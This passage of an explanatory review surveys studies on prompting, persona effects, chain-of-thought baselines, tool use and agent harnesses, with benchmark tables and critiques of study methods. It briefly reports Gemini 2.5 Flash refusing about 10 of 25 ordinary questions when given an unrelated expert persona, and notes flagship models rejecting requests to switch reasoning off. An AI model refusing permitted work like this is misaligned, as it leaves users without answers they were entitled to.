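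Some personas hurt performance, though. Several models did worse when told they were a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 10 of every 25 attempts when cast as an expert in an unrelated field. The same model scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond when told it was a "young child", but that could easily be due to chance, given the dozens of comparisons.

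Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people once assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today". The study doesn't show a decline, because it included no older models for comparison. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2024 that personas made no significant difference in most cases. Personas do change tone, which Meincke still considers very useful.

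### Old prompts on newer models

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The prompt "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The gains were smaller for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, which rose from 83.8% to 86.1%, and for Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 88.6% to 90.9%.

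Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, also helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score to 74.2% at best. When the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, its score stayed near 84%, so the problem seems to be having to copy someone else's style rather than the examples themselves. DeepSeek also reported that few-shot prompts consistently made its reasoning model R1 worse.

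The scoring method can badly distort these comparisons. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when software looked for the answer in the dataset's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final number.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested one elaborate prompt on three OpenAI models. The prompt told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with the question alone, 93% with a step-by-step request and 97% with the elaborate prompt. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With the step-by-step request, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice, and the elaborate prompt's rules prevented this.

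On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with either the bare question or the rules, and 96.4% with the step-by-step request. Told to avoid common sense, it took "two times older" to mean three times the age. Khan calls the reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5 the "Prompting Inversion". The GPT-5 result is fairly solid, with 79 errors under the rules against 48 under the step-by-step request. The GPT-4o result rests on a difference of four problems, each tried once. Even if the prompts gave different results on only those four, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight.

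Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) report in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* that results for programming depend on the model family. They had an older and a newer model from each of three families write 195 Python functions, running each prompt three times. The table shows how many more functions each model got right, on average, than with a plain request. "Contrastive" prompts contain both correct and deliberately wrong worked examples.

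| Model | Few-shot | Step by step | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain little from structured prompts while Qwen models continue to benefit. The counts support a weaker version of this claim. GPT-4o gained less than its predecessor from ordinary examples, but slightly more from contrastive ones. Every prompt in the table made the older Qwen model worse, so there was no earlier benefit to continue. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. With the plain request, Qwen2.5 solved 69 functions in one run and 75 in another. All six models were also old when the results were published.

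### Wording that suits one model

Larger models seem less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls steadily as models within a series get larger, and drops sharply once the prompt contains a single example.

A tuned prompt may still be worth having, but it may not work on another model. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined four prompts that automatic optimisers had tuned on one model to raise its accuracy on the groups of examples it handled worst. None of the gains carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. On GPT-4o-mini, all four prompts lowered this accuracy, although the model had started out about as accurate as the first model and largely struggled with the same groups. The optimisers had apparently fitted the prompts to the first model's particular mistakes.

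Prompt optimisation can still help recent models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisations across eight models on chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved enough to overtake two models that had started ahead of it. But some optimisers produced no prompt better than the original, and the weakest models stayed far behind even after significant improvements.

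### The trouble with "direct" answers

To measure how much a reasoning prompt improves a model's score, researchers need the same model's score without reasoning. They usually get it by asking the model to give only its answer. Ariel and colleagues call this the requested baseline and point out that the model can ignore the request. Of 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline, 16 left the model free to write out its reasoning.

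Their alternative is a forced baseline, in which they prefill the reply with the opening of an answer box and stop the model after at most 16 more tokens, leaving it almost no room to reason. They tested 29 downloadable models of up to 35 billion parameters on the same questions under three conditions: with "Let's think step by step", with a request for the answer alone, and with a forced answer. Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, so the results don't depend on one phrasing.

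Even when told to show no working, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions from both GSM8K and MATH-500, and on 32% from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The share on GSM8K ranged from 0% to 100% between models. Another model, whose judgements were checked against human raters, read a sample of the answers for reasoning. It found a real step towards the solution in 68% of the long MATH-500 answers and 44% of the long BIG-Bench Hard answers. Short answers almost never contained such a step.

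Suppose a model scores 90% when it reasons and 50% when it can't, so reasoning adds 40 points. If it reasons on three-quarters of the questions even when asked for the answer alone, its "direct" score will be about 80%, and an experimenter will report a gain of only 10 points.

In general, let C be the accuracy with chain of thought, F the forced accuracy, R the requested accuracy and w the share of requested answers that run long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

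R ≈ w · C + (1 − w) · F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R ≈ (1 − w) · (C − F)

The measured gain is therefore the forced-baseline gain multiplied by the share of questions on which the model follows the instruction. The table shows this calculation for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its built-in reasoning switched off.

| Test | Long answers (w) | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Forced gain × (1 − w) |
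|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

On MATH-500, 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) is about 3.4, close to the 2.7 points from the usual method. The model was already reasoning in writing on about four questions out of five, so the 2.7 doesn't show that it hardly needs to.

Changing the baseline also reversed which model seemed to benefit more in about one in five pairs of models. On MATH-500, a model with baseline accuracy 10 points higher gained about 11 points more from chain of thought under the forced baseline, but only 0.3 points more under the requested one. Whether stronger models appear to benefit much more can therefore depend on how a study obtains the direct answers.

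The choice of baseline even reversed the apparent effect of few-shot prompts. Giving the models five GSM8K questions with only their final answers appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points under the requested baseline, but to raise it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples taught the models something useful, but also led them to answer without working through the problem, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%.

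Besides removing the reasoning, the forced baseline can disturb how a model answers, because it starts the reply and cuts it short. It affected one model in the panel unusually badly. The correction also failed on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names, so a long answer doesn't indicate reasoning. Ariel and colleagues say that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, and that a company that will ask its models for short answers should measure them that way. But the requested baseline is sensitive to wording. Changing the one sentence that asks for the answer reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline.

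The Wharton study's baseline prompt asks models to "Answer directly", but reasoning models can still reason before they answer. The small gains these models get from being prompted to think step by step therefore mostly reflect a comparison of reasoning with reasoning, and are little evidence of how much reasoning itself helps.

### Does written reasoning matter less?

The evidence suggests that asking a model to write out its reasoning matters less as models improve. Arguments that prompting is fading often combine this with two claims the evidence doesn't support: that written reasoning itself matters less, and that telling a model facts about its task matters less.

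Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tried to stop six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, from writing out their reasoning. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points.

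For four of the models, the team also prefilled the response with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice, and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions. Some of the open-ended drop may come from the format, since the scoring counted only the first box and some models left it empty or reasoned inside it. Still, a fall of 51 points strongly suggests that writing out the steps continues to help. Multiple-choice tests like GPQA Diamond probably understate this benefit.

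How much a model needs to write depends on how hard it finds the question. Qwen4-Max gained only 6 points from reasoning on school arithmetic, even against forced answers, because it can do most of those sums without written working. It gained 16 points on MATH-500, while the one-third of smaller models that benefited most gained an average of 56, even against requested answers. As models improve, fewer questions on a fixed test will need written working, but harder questions can still need it.

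### Does asking for it matter less?

Asking a model to reason helps much less than it used to, because most new models reason without being asked. The clearest evidence comes from *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), which compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests, using the same questions and scoring throughout. On eight model setups with no built-in reasoning, five ways of asking for reasoning each raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points. These included "think step by step", a request to plan first, and a request to invent similar problems. The differences between the five were too small to distinguish from chance. On four models that already reasoned, none of these prompts changed accuracy by more than about half a point.

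Switching on a model's built-in reasoning had a larger but uneven effect, raising GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Preet and colleagues confirmed that neither model produced hidden reasoning tokens when the setting was off. That check wouldn't detect reasoning in the visible answer, so the figure for Claude may have the same problem as other requested baselines. This is less of a concern for GPT-5.4, since Lei and colleagues found that it usually gives bare answers to multiple-choice questions, even when prompted to think step by step.

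Once reasoning was turned on, allowing more of it added little. Raising the token limit eightfold added only 0.5 to 2.1 points, mainly because the models used no more than a fifth of the larger limit.

Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default and reject requests to turn reasoning off. Users of these models gain little by adding "think step by step", but may still lose accuracy by demanding an answer with no working.

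### Does telling a model facts matter less?

Even a better model can't work out by reasoning alone how many days of leave the driver in Lyon gets. It still needs the memo and the handbook.

*SkillCenter* (2026) describes 260 small tasks that each depended on an arbitrary rule nobody could guess from the question, such as an invented checksum. Every model tested solved 0% of these tasks without the rule and between 72% and 100% with it in the prompt. But on ordinary programming tasks that the models could already handle, retrieved instructions helped no more than irrelevant text of similar length, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly worse with the instructions.

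Supplying the missing rule is therefore expansion. "Think step by step" adds no such information, so it can only help a model use what it already has.

The reasoning model o4-mini gained about 3% from a step-by-step request in the Wharton study, but a manual describing the procedures raised its success rate on a benchmark of telephone-company support tasks from 42.1% to 59.4%, according to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026). GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained about as much from the manual, rising from 34.2% to 51.8%. With the manual, each model also solved more than half of the tasks it had failed in all four attempts without it, though four failures are weak evidence that a model could not do a task unaided.

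Stronger models from 2026 still gain from written guidance. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), providing it for each task raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.7% to 40.9% over 842 tasks, and GLM-5.2's from 20.0% to 36.8%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that the better model needs the guidance less.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found the largest gains where documents spelled out a specific procedure. In security and compliance work, where documents supplied checklists, exact commands and report formats, scores for following instructions rose by 30.3 points. Documents that offered only general principles, as many did for software testing and data analysis, helped less. In the ten *SkillsBench* (2026) tasks where written procedures helped most, scores rose by an average of 67 points, and one intrusion-detection task went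 from 0% to 81.5%.

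## What do tools give a model that a prompt cannot?

A prompt can supply facts a model lacks, but somebody has to choose those facts before the model writes. The haulage company can paste in the right handbook only if it already knows which subsidiary runs the Lyon depot. With a tool, the text that enters the context depends on what the model has written so far. It can even be text nobody has seen before, such as the output of a program the model has just written.

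### One tool call, step by step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop for a search engine. The prompt tells the model to put any search query between two markers and its final answer between two others. When the model closes a query, such as "Lyon depot subsidiary", the software pauses the model, runs the search and appends the passages it finds. The model then continues and can search again. The loop ends when the model closes an answer. If the model stops without closing either, the software appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

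Models can run code in the same way. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes Python between markers, and an isolated environment called a sandbox runs it. The sandbox returns error messages as well as results, so the model can correct its code.

Some tools, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter, compute the text they return, and others, such as a search engine, fetch it. A third group checks work the model has already done.

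Some checking tools are more reliable than others. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate mathematical problems into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. One tool compiles the translation and reports any errors. But a translation can compile and still state a different problem, so another tool asks two language models whether the meaning matches and passes the translation only if both say it does. On a test with subtly altered translations, each of these two models alone accepted 8–10% of the wrong ones. Together they accepted 6%, but they also rejected 40% of the correct ones.

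### A hash and a loop over ten million numbers

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a proof that tools expand what a model can do. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a string of m bits that looks random. They idealise it as a box that picks a random output for each new input and always gives the same output for the same input. Without the box, a model can only guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the model produces a certain correct solution with probability p when it has the tool, then without the tool the same model produces it with probability

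p · 2⁻ᵐ

The second factor is about one in a million for a 20-bit hash and about one in 10⁷⁷ for a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256. Whatever threshold below p we set for counting a solution as accessible, a long enough hash makes the solution inaccessible without the tool. The other half of the proof is that a model can always ignore its tool, so having one doesn't reduce what the model can do. In practice, though, models sometimes use a tool when they would have done better without it.

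Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search. Repeated guessing soon finds the answer to the Lyon question, which is like a four-bit hash because there are only 16 plausible numbers. The exact wording of a page in the handbook is far harder to guess, more like a hash of several hundred bits.

Real hash functions are published procedures, though, so a model could in principle work through one in writing. Lin and Xu also argue that such written work can be too long. Suppose a problem requires checking every number from 1 to 10,000,000. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, and the loop hardly gets longer if ten million becomes ten billion. Writing out every check would take 100 million tokens, even at ten tokens per number, and Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384 tokens per reply.

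A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of completing it within B, counting the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. For any B, solving a large enough problem step by step in text exceeds the budget, while a program that solves it still fits.

These theorems show that a model can do some tasks with a tool that it can't realistically do without one. They don't show how many real tasks are like this. The budget theorem also concerns methods rather than answers, so a model may still reach the same answer by a shorter method. For example, it can add up the numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of a loop. Both arguments assume that the model writes the right call, and the budget counts tokens but not running time, so a program counts as feasible even if it would take a century to run.

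### The experiment on 512 hard problems

Lin and Xu tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train it to use a Python interpreter, then compared it with a text-only model on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each model made 256 attempts at each problem.

The tool-using model solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the total) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Its pass@1 was 51.3%, against 35.9% for the text-only model, and its pass@256 was 82.0%, against 68.4%. If the tool had only made the model more reliable, most of the pass@1 gap should have closed by 256 attempts.

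To test whether the interpreter helped only with calculation, Lin and Xu had another model rate how much each problem's solution depends on standard computation rather than mathematical insight. The gap was widest on the most computational problems, but it was still about 9 points at 256 attempts on the least computational ones. Code can help even with a problem that doesn't look computational. In one example, the model had to find which polygons with sides of two different lengths fit inside a certain circle. It turned this into an equation with two whole-number parameters, wrote a program to test all 10,000 allowed pairs, and counted 940 that worked.

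These gains combine the effects of the interpreter and the extra training, because the text-only model in this comparison was the original Qwen3-8B, without that training. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version by reinforcement learning, but they didn't use it for the coverage results, so we can't tell how much of the 15.4% comes from each.

### Tools added to unchanged models

Other experiments give models tools without further training. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a puzzle with a hidden logical formula made up of many terms. The model sees the first g terms and 32 rows of data, and must cancel the effect of all the known terms before it can find the next one. A random guess is right one time in 220.

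With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved 10 of 10 puzzles and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 6 of 10. With 255 known terms, Sol solved 1 of 100 and Opus solved none. When the models could write and run code, Sol solved 44 of 46 puzzles of this size (server errors stopped four others) and Opus solved 49 of 50. The prompt contained all the information in both conditions, so the tool helped by carrying out a long calculation without slips.

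A further test on two small Qwen3 models shows that having the correct program in the prompt is no substitute for running it. After a model had solved a puzzle with 31 known terms, Koplow and colleagues left its working program and the output in the context, turned off code execution, and asked for the next term. The models could revise their answers three times, but accuracy never exceeded 0.4%, about the same as guessing.

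This puzzle suits code unusually well. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of problems, such as scheduling and graph colouring, in which a model must find an arrangement that meets every constraint or report that none exists. The tools were Python and general-purpose solvers, which search for such arrangements. The table shows accuracy on the 329 harder problems for seven of the models.

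| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | +37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | +23.4 |

The average gain was 28 points for the six frontier models and about 20 points for all twelve. Gains didn't simply rise or fall with a model's strength. GPT-5.5 was the best model without tools and had less room to improve. Sonnet gained most, partly because Pati and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning, so the solver did work the model would otherwise have had to do in writing. Llama's gain is less meaningful than it seems, since a model that always answers "no solution" would score 30.7%.

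Some of the gains may be small because of how the models handled the loop of tool calls. The software stopped each run after eight rounds but didn't tell the models it would. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gained 2.5 points, failed to submit an answer in 180 runs, and its last message contained a correct one in only 19 of them. GPT-5.5 failed to submit in 88 runs, but its last message contained a correct answer in 67 of them. When Pati and colleagues replayed the runs with a limit of four rounds, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. They also used only one prompt format, and *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that tools make comparisons between models more sensitive to the prompt's wording.

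Gains are smaller when a program can do only part of the work. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) chose 1,000 competition problems for which Python was useful but not sufficient. Access to Python raised the average accuracy of seven commercial models from 37.8% to 43.3%. The reasoning model o4-mini improved from 45.1% to 64.4% and GPT-5 from 67.5% to 71.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

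The models with tools also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions, 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for the models without tools. Some tested many cases by computer and treated the pattern as proven. Anyone who needs only the final number may not mind this, but it matters if the task is to write a proof.

Tools can also make up for weak perception. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that Python substantially improved o3's answers on abstract puzzles shown as images, probably because it let the model use image-processing software. When the puzzles were given as text, additional reasoning helped more than Python did.

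### Knowing when to call, what to ask and what to believe

A tool helps only if the model calls it when needed. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define this need separately for each model. They had each model answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions.

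In tests, four small models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed on only 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed on 39.0%. An unnecessary calculation may only waste time, so Llama's missed calls are probably worse.

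A simple classifier could often determine from the models' internal activations whether a tool was necessary, especially in arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that in most of the wrong choices, the model had correctly represented whether it needed a tool but didn't act on that information.

The model must also write a useful request. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of factual questions. On average, it answered 18.1% correctly without search and only 20.6% when prompted to write its own search queries. When software searched with the original question and pasted in the results, it answered 30.4% correctly. The model could use the passages but was poor at writing queries to find them. A model can also use code poorly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a contest problem on which the same model, given Python, took an inefficient route to a wrong answer.

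After a tool returns a result, the model has to judge it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a retrieved page replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In other cases, a search found nothing and the model reported "insufficient information", even though it could have answered from memory.

### When a calculator lowers accuracy

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Tools All We Need?* that access to a calculator made three models much worse at school arithmetic. To find out why, they added the parts of tool use one at a time. First they used the format of a tool-using prompt without any tool. Then they let the models make tool calls but returned a meaningless placeholder, and finally they connected a real calculator.

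| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls return a placeholder | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Calls return real results | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Replacing the placeholders with real results helped a great deal, but not enough to make up for the earlier losses. Zhang and colleagues call these losses a "tool-use tax" and attribute most of them to the calling procedure. The placeholder condition probably exaggerates the losses from the calling procedure, because a useless reply can mislead a model. The overall drop of 14 to 33 points doesn't depend on that condition.

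Their explanation also stresses the irrelevant details they had added to many of the questions. But the drop was at least as large on the base questions, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it. Even when the tool returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, still below its score with no tool. The models could already do these sums, so the calculator could help little, and the procedure for using it could only lower their scores. On factual questions with search tools, the loss was at most 2.5 points.

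### Training a model to use tools

Training can remove much of this difficulty. Feng and colleagues took worked solutions to mathematics problems and replaced the manual calculations with code and its output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward didn't depend on whether the model used code or whether the code ran.

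On the AIME 2024 contest, the untrained model scored 26.7%. Fine-tuning on the examples, with the interpreter available, raised the score to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 67.0%. A text-only version, also fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning, reached 40.0% after more than twice as many training steps. During reinforcement learning with the interpreter, the share of replies containing code rose to nearly 98%, while the average reply shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

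Both this method and Search-R1 leave the tool's output out of the training objective. Otherwise the model would learn to predict search results or program output, which the tool supplies anyway. For Qwen2.5-7B, Jin and colleagues found that leaving out the tool's output raised the average score on their factual questions from 34.3% to 43.1%. Reinforcement learning without search reached 27.6%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, training with search reached 30.3%, only slightly above the 27.0% from pasting in search results.

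A model can learn to use tools without worked examples. *ToRL* (2025) trained base models directly by reinforcement learning with a code interpreter, and its 7-billion-weight model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 points above the same approach without the tool. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on examples carries over poorly to unfamiliar tools, and they design rewards for choosing the right tool and filling in its parameters. Later work has focused on making training stable. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes one such method, SimpleTIR, which discards attempts that contain a turn with neither code nor an answer.

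Using tools more often doesn't always make a model more accurate. Lin and Xu changed their training to reward earlier tool calls. The model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy didn't change.

To separate the effect of training from that of the tool, Zhai and colleagues gave the same search engine to trained and untrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They tested them on 100 questions that each needed two linked searches. The untrained model solved 77 questions at least once in 64 attempts. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, including five that the untrained model missed, but it missed one that the untrained model solved. If training made no difference to which questions a model could solve, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Fine-tuning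 on expert searches for the same problems used in reinforcement learning lowered the count to 73.

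## How much does the harness matter, and for which models?

Some failures in the tool experiments came from the harness, the software surrounding the model. For example, the eight-round limit often cut GPT-5.5 off before it had submitted a correct answer. That limit is one of many choices made in designing a harness.

### What a harness does in a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop charges the wrong total on some orders. The model can only read and write text, so the harness has to do everything else.

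The harness starts by building a prompt from its standing instructions, the developer's request and descriptions of the tools. Goose, an open-source coding agent, also includes a list of the project's files. OpenCode, another open-source agent, leaves the model to look for the files.

The model replies with an action, such as a search for every file that mentions "total". The harness checks that its rules allow the action, then runs it. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, gives the model only a command line and runs about one command per round. Larger harnesses add separate tools for finding, reading and editing files.

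When a search returns thousands of lines, the harness can show the model all of them, or save them to a file and show only a preview and the file's location. After dozens of rounds, the history of actions and results may no longer fit in the context window, so the harness has to delete or summarise some of it. Some harnesses also keep a to-do list in the prompt, or pass part of the job to a subagent, a separate series of model calls that starts with an empty history and returns a short report.

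Eventually the model outputs a message saying it has fixed the bug. A simple harness then stops, while a more thorough one first runs the project's tests and sends any failures back to the model. The harness also needs a limit on rounds, time or cost, because some runs would otherwise never end.

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) sort these jobs into six parts: what the model observes, how the harness assembles the model's context, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on the work.

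In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what individual harness components contribute by adding them one at a time to mini-SWE-agent. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent writes a whole program from scratch and can run a reference version to see how it behaves. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1. The table shows the change in score, in points.

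| Change to the harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add file tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Add subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Add context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Add all components | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Use OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Use Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Compression cut prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but it probably also removed requirements and test results that the models needed later. General-purpose subagents, with roles such as "architecture design", lowered scores too.

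The better harnesses changed how the models explored. On one task, Qwen with the minimal harness ran the reference program 133 times, and its own program passed 25% of the tests. With all the harness components, it ran the reference program 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, Qwen with the minimal harness ran the reference program only 3 times before writing its own, which passed 62% of the tests. With the fuller harness, it ran the reference program 45 times and passed 75%.

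### One model, several harnesses

Swapping one complete harness for another can make a much larger difference. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ready-made harnesses on four sets of tasks, with one fixed model for each set. OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus require searching documents, Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, and GAIA has general-assistant questions that require web browsing, files and code.

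| Tasks | OpenCode | Goose | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 72.7% | 50.5% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 43.4% | 61.5% | 65.7% | 70.1% | 43.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 60.7% | 43.4% | 39.3% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| GAIA | 46.9% | 20.7% | 50.8% | 17.2% | 20.2% |

The best and worst harnesses differ by 23 to 34 points in every row, but no harness is best in all of them. OpenCode scores highest on Terminal-Bench and lowest on BrowseComp-Plus. The minimal mini-SWE-agent is best on both document tasks and worst on GAIA. Speed may explain some of these differences, because a run that exceeded the time limit scored zero.

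*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five commercial models. The first uses ReAct, a common loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh context. Each model made three attempts at 53 easier GAIA questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

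The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap shrinks to 14 points if crashed runs count as wrong answers. Some runs crashed because Anthropic's software library couldn't read an error code that Anthropic's interface sometimes returned while fetching a web page. The crashes mostly affected the two planning harnesses.

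Neither figure is quite right. Counting crashed runs as wrong answers understates the planning harnesses' performance, because the crashes came from a faulty library, not from bad plans. But leaving those runs out may overstate it, because runs that fetch many pages are more likely to hit the fault and probably involve harder questions.

The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the two planning harnesses had a text editor and a search tool that used the model provider's own search service where possible. Starace concludes that separate roles help Claude models but not Gemini or GPT-5.5, but the different search tools could explain that pattern equally well. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, although the registered plan was to use it. A written plan may help less when a model already reasons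 at length.

The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them avoids one of these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions when it planned once and then executed, and 75.2% with the three roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier questions with the plan-then-execute harness, about 23 points below its best result. The way a harness organises the work can therefore affect scores even when the tools are the same, and the design that works best for one model can be the worst for another.

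Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, keeping the instructions nearly the same. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% with Goose and 50% with each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% with Goose and 46% with each of the others. Even the 8-point difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

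The harnesses failed in different ways. Goose usually gave up when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of rounds, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences may matter more to a company than a few points of accuracy, because someone has to catch the wrong solutions.

Vats and Golev also report that, with Qwen, OpenCode used 1.1 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, a difference of about 40-fold. This comparison is doubtful because Goose's total works out at only about 750 tokens per round, and a harness normally has to send the model its instructions, tool descriptions and history every round. The totals may not cover the same things, since Goose's figure is a single total, while those for OpenCode and OpenHands explicitly include text that the provider had cached from earlier rounds. OpenCode and OpenHands use the same accounting,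 and the difference between them was 1.4-fold for Qwen and 1.8-fold for MiniMax.

### How much of the difference is noise?

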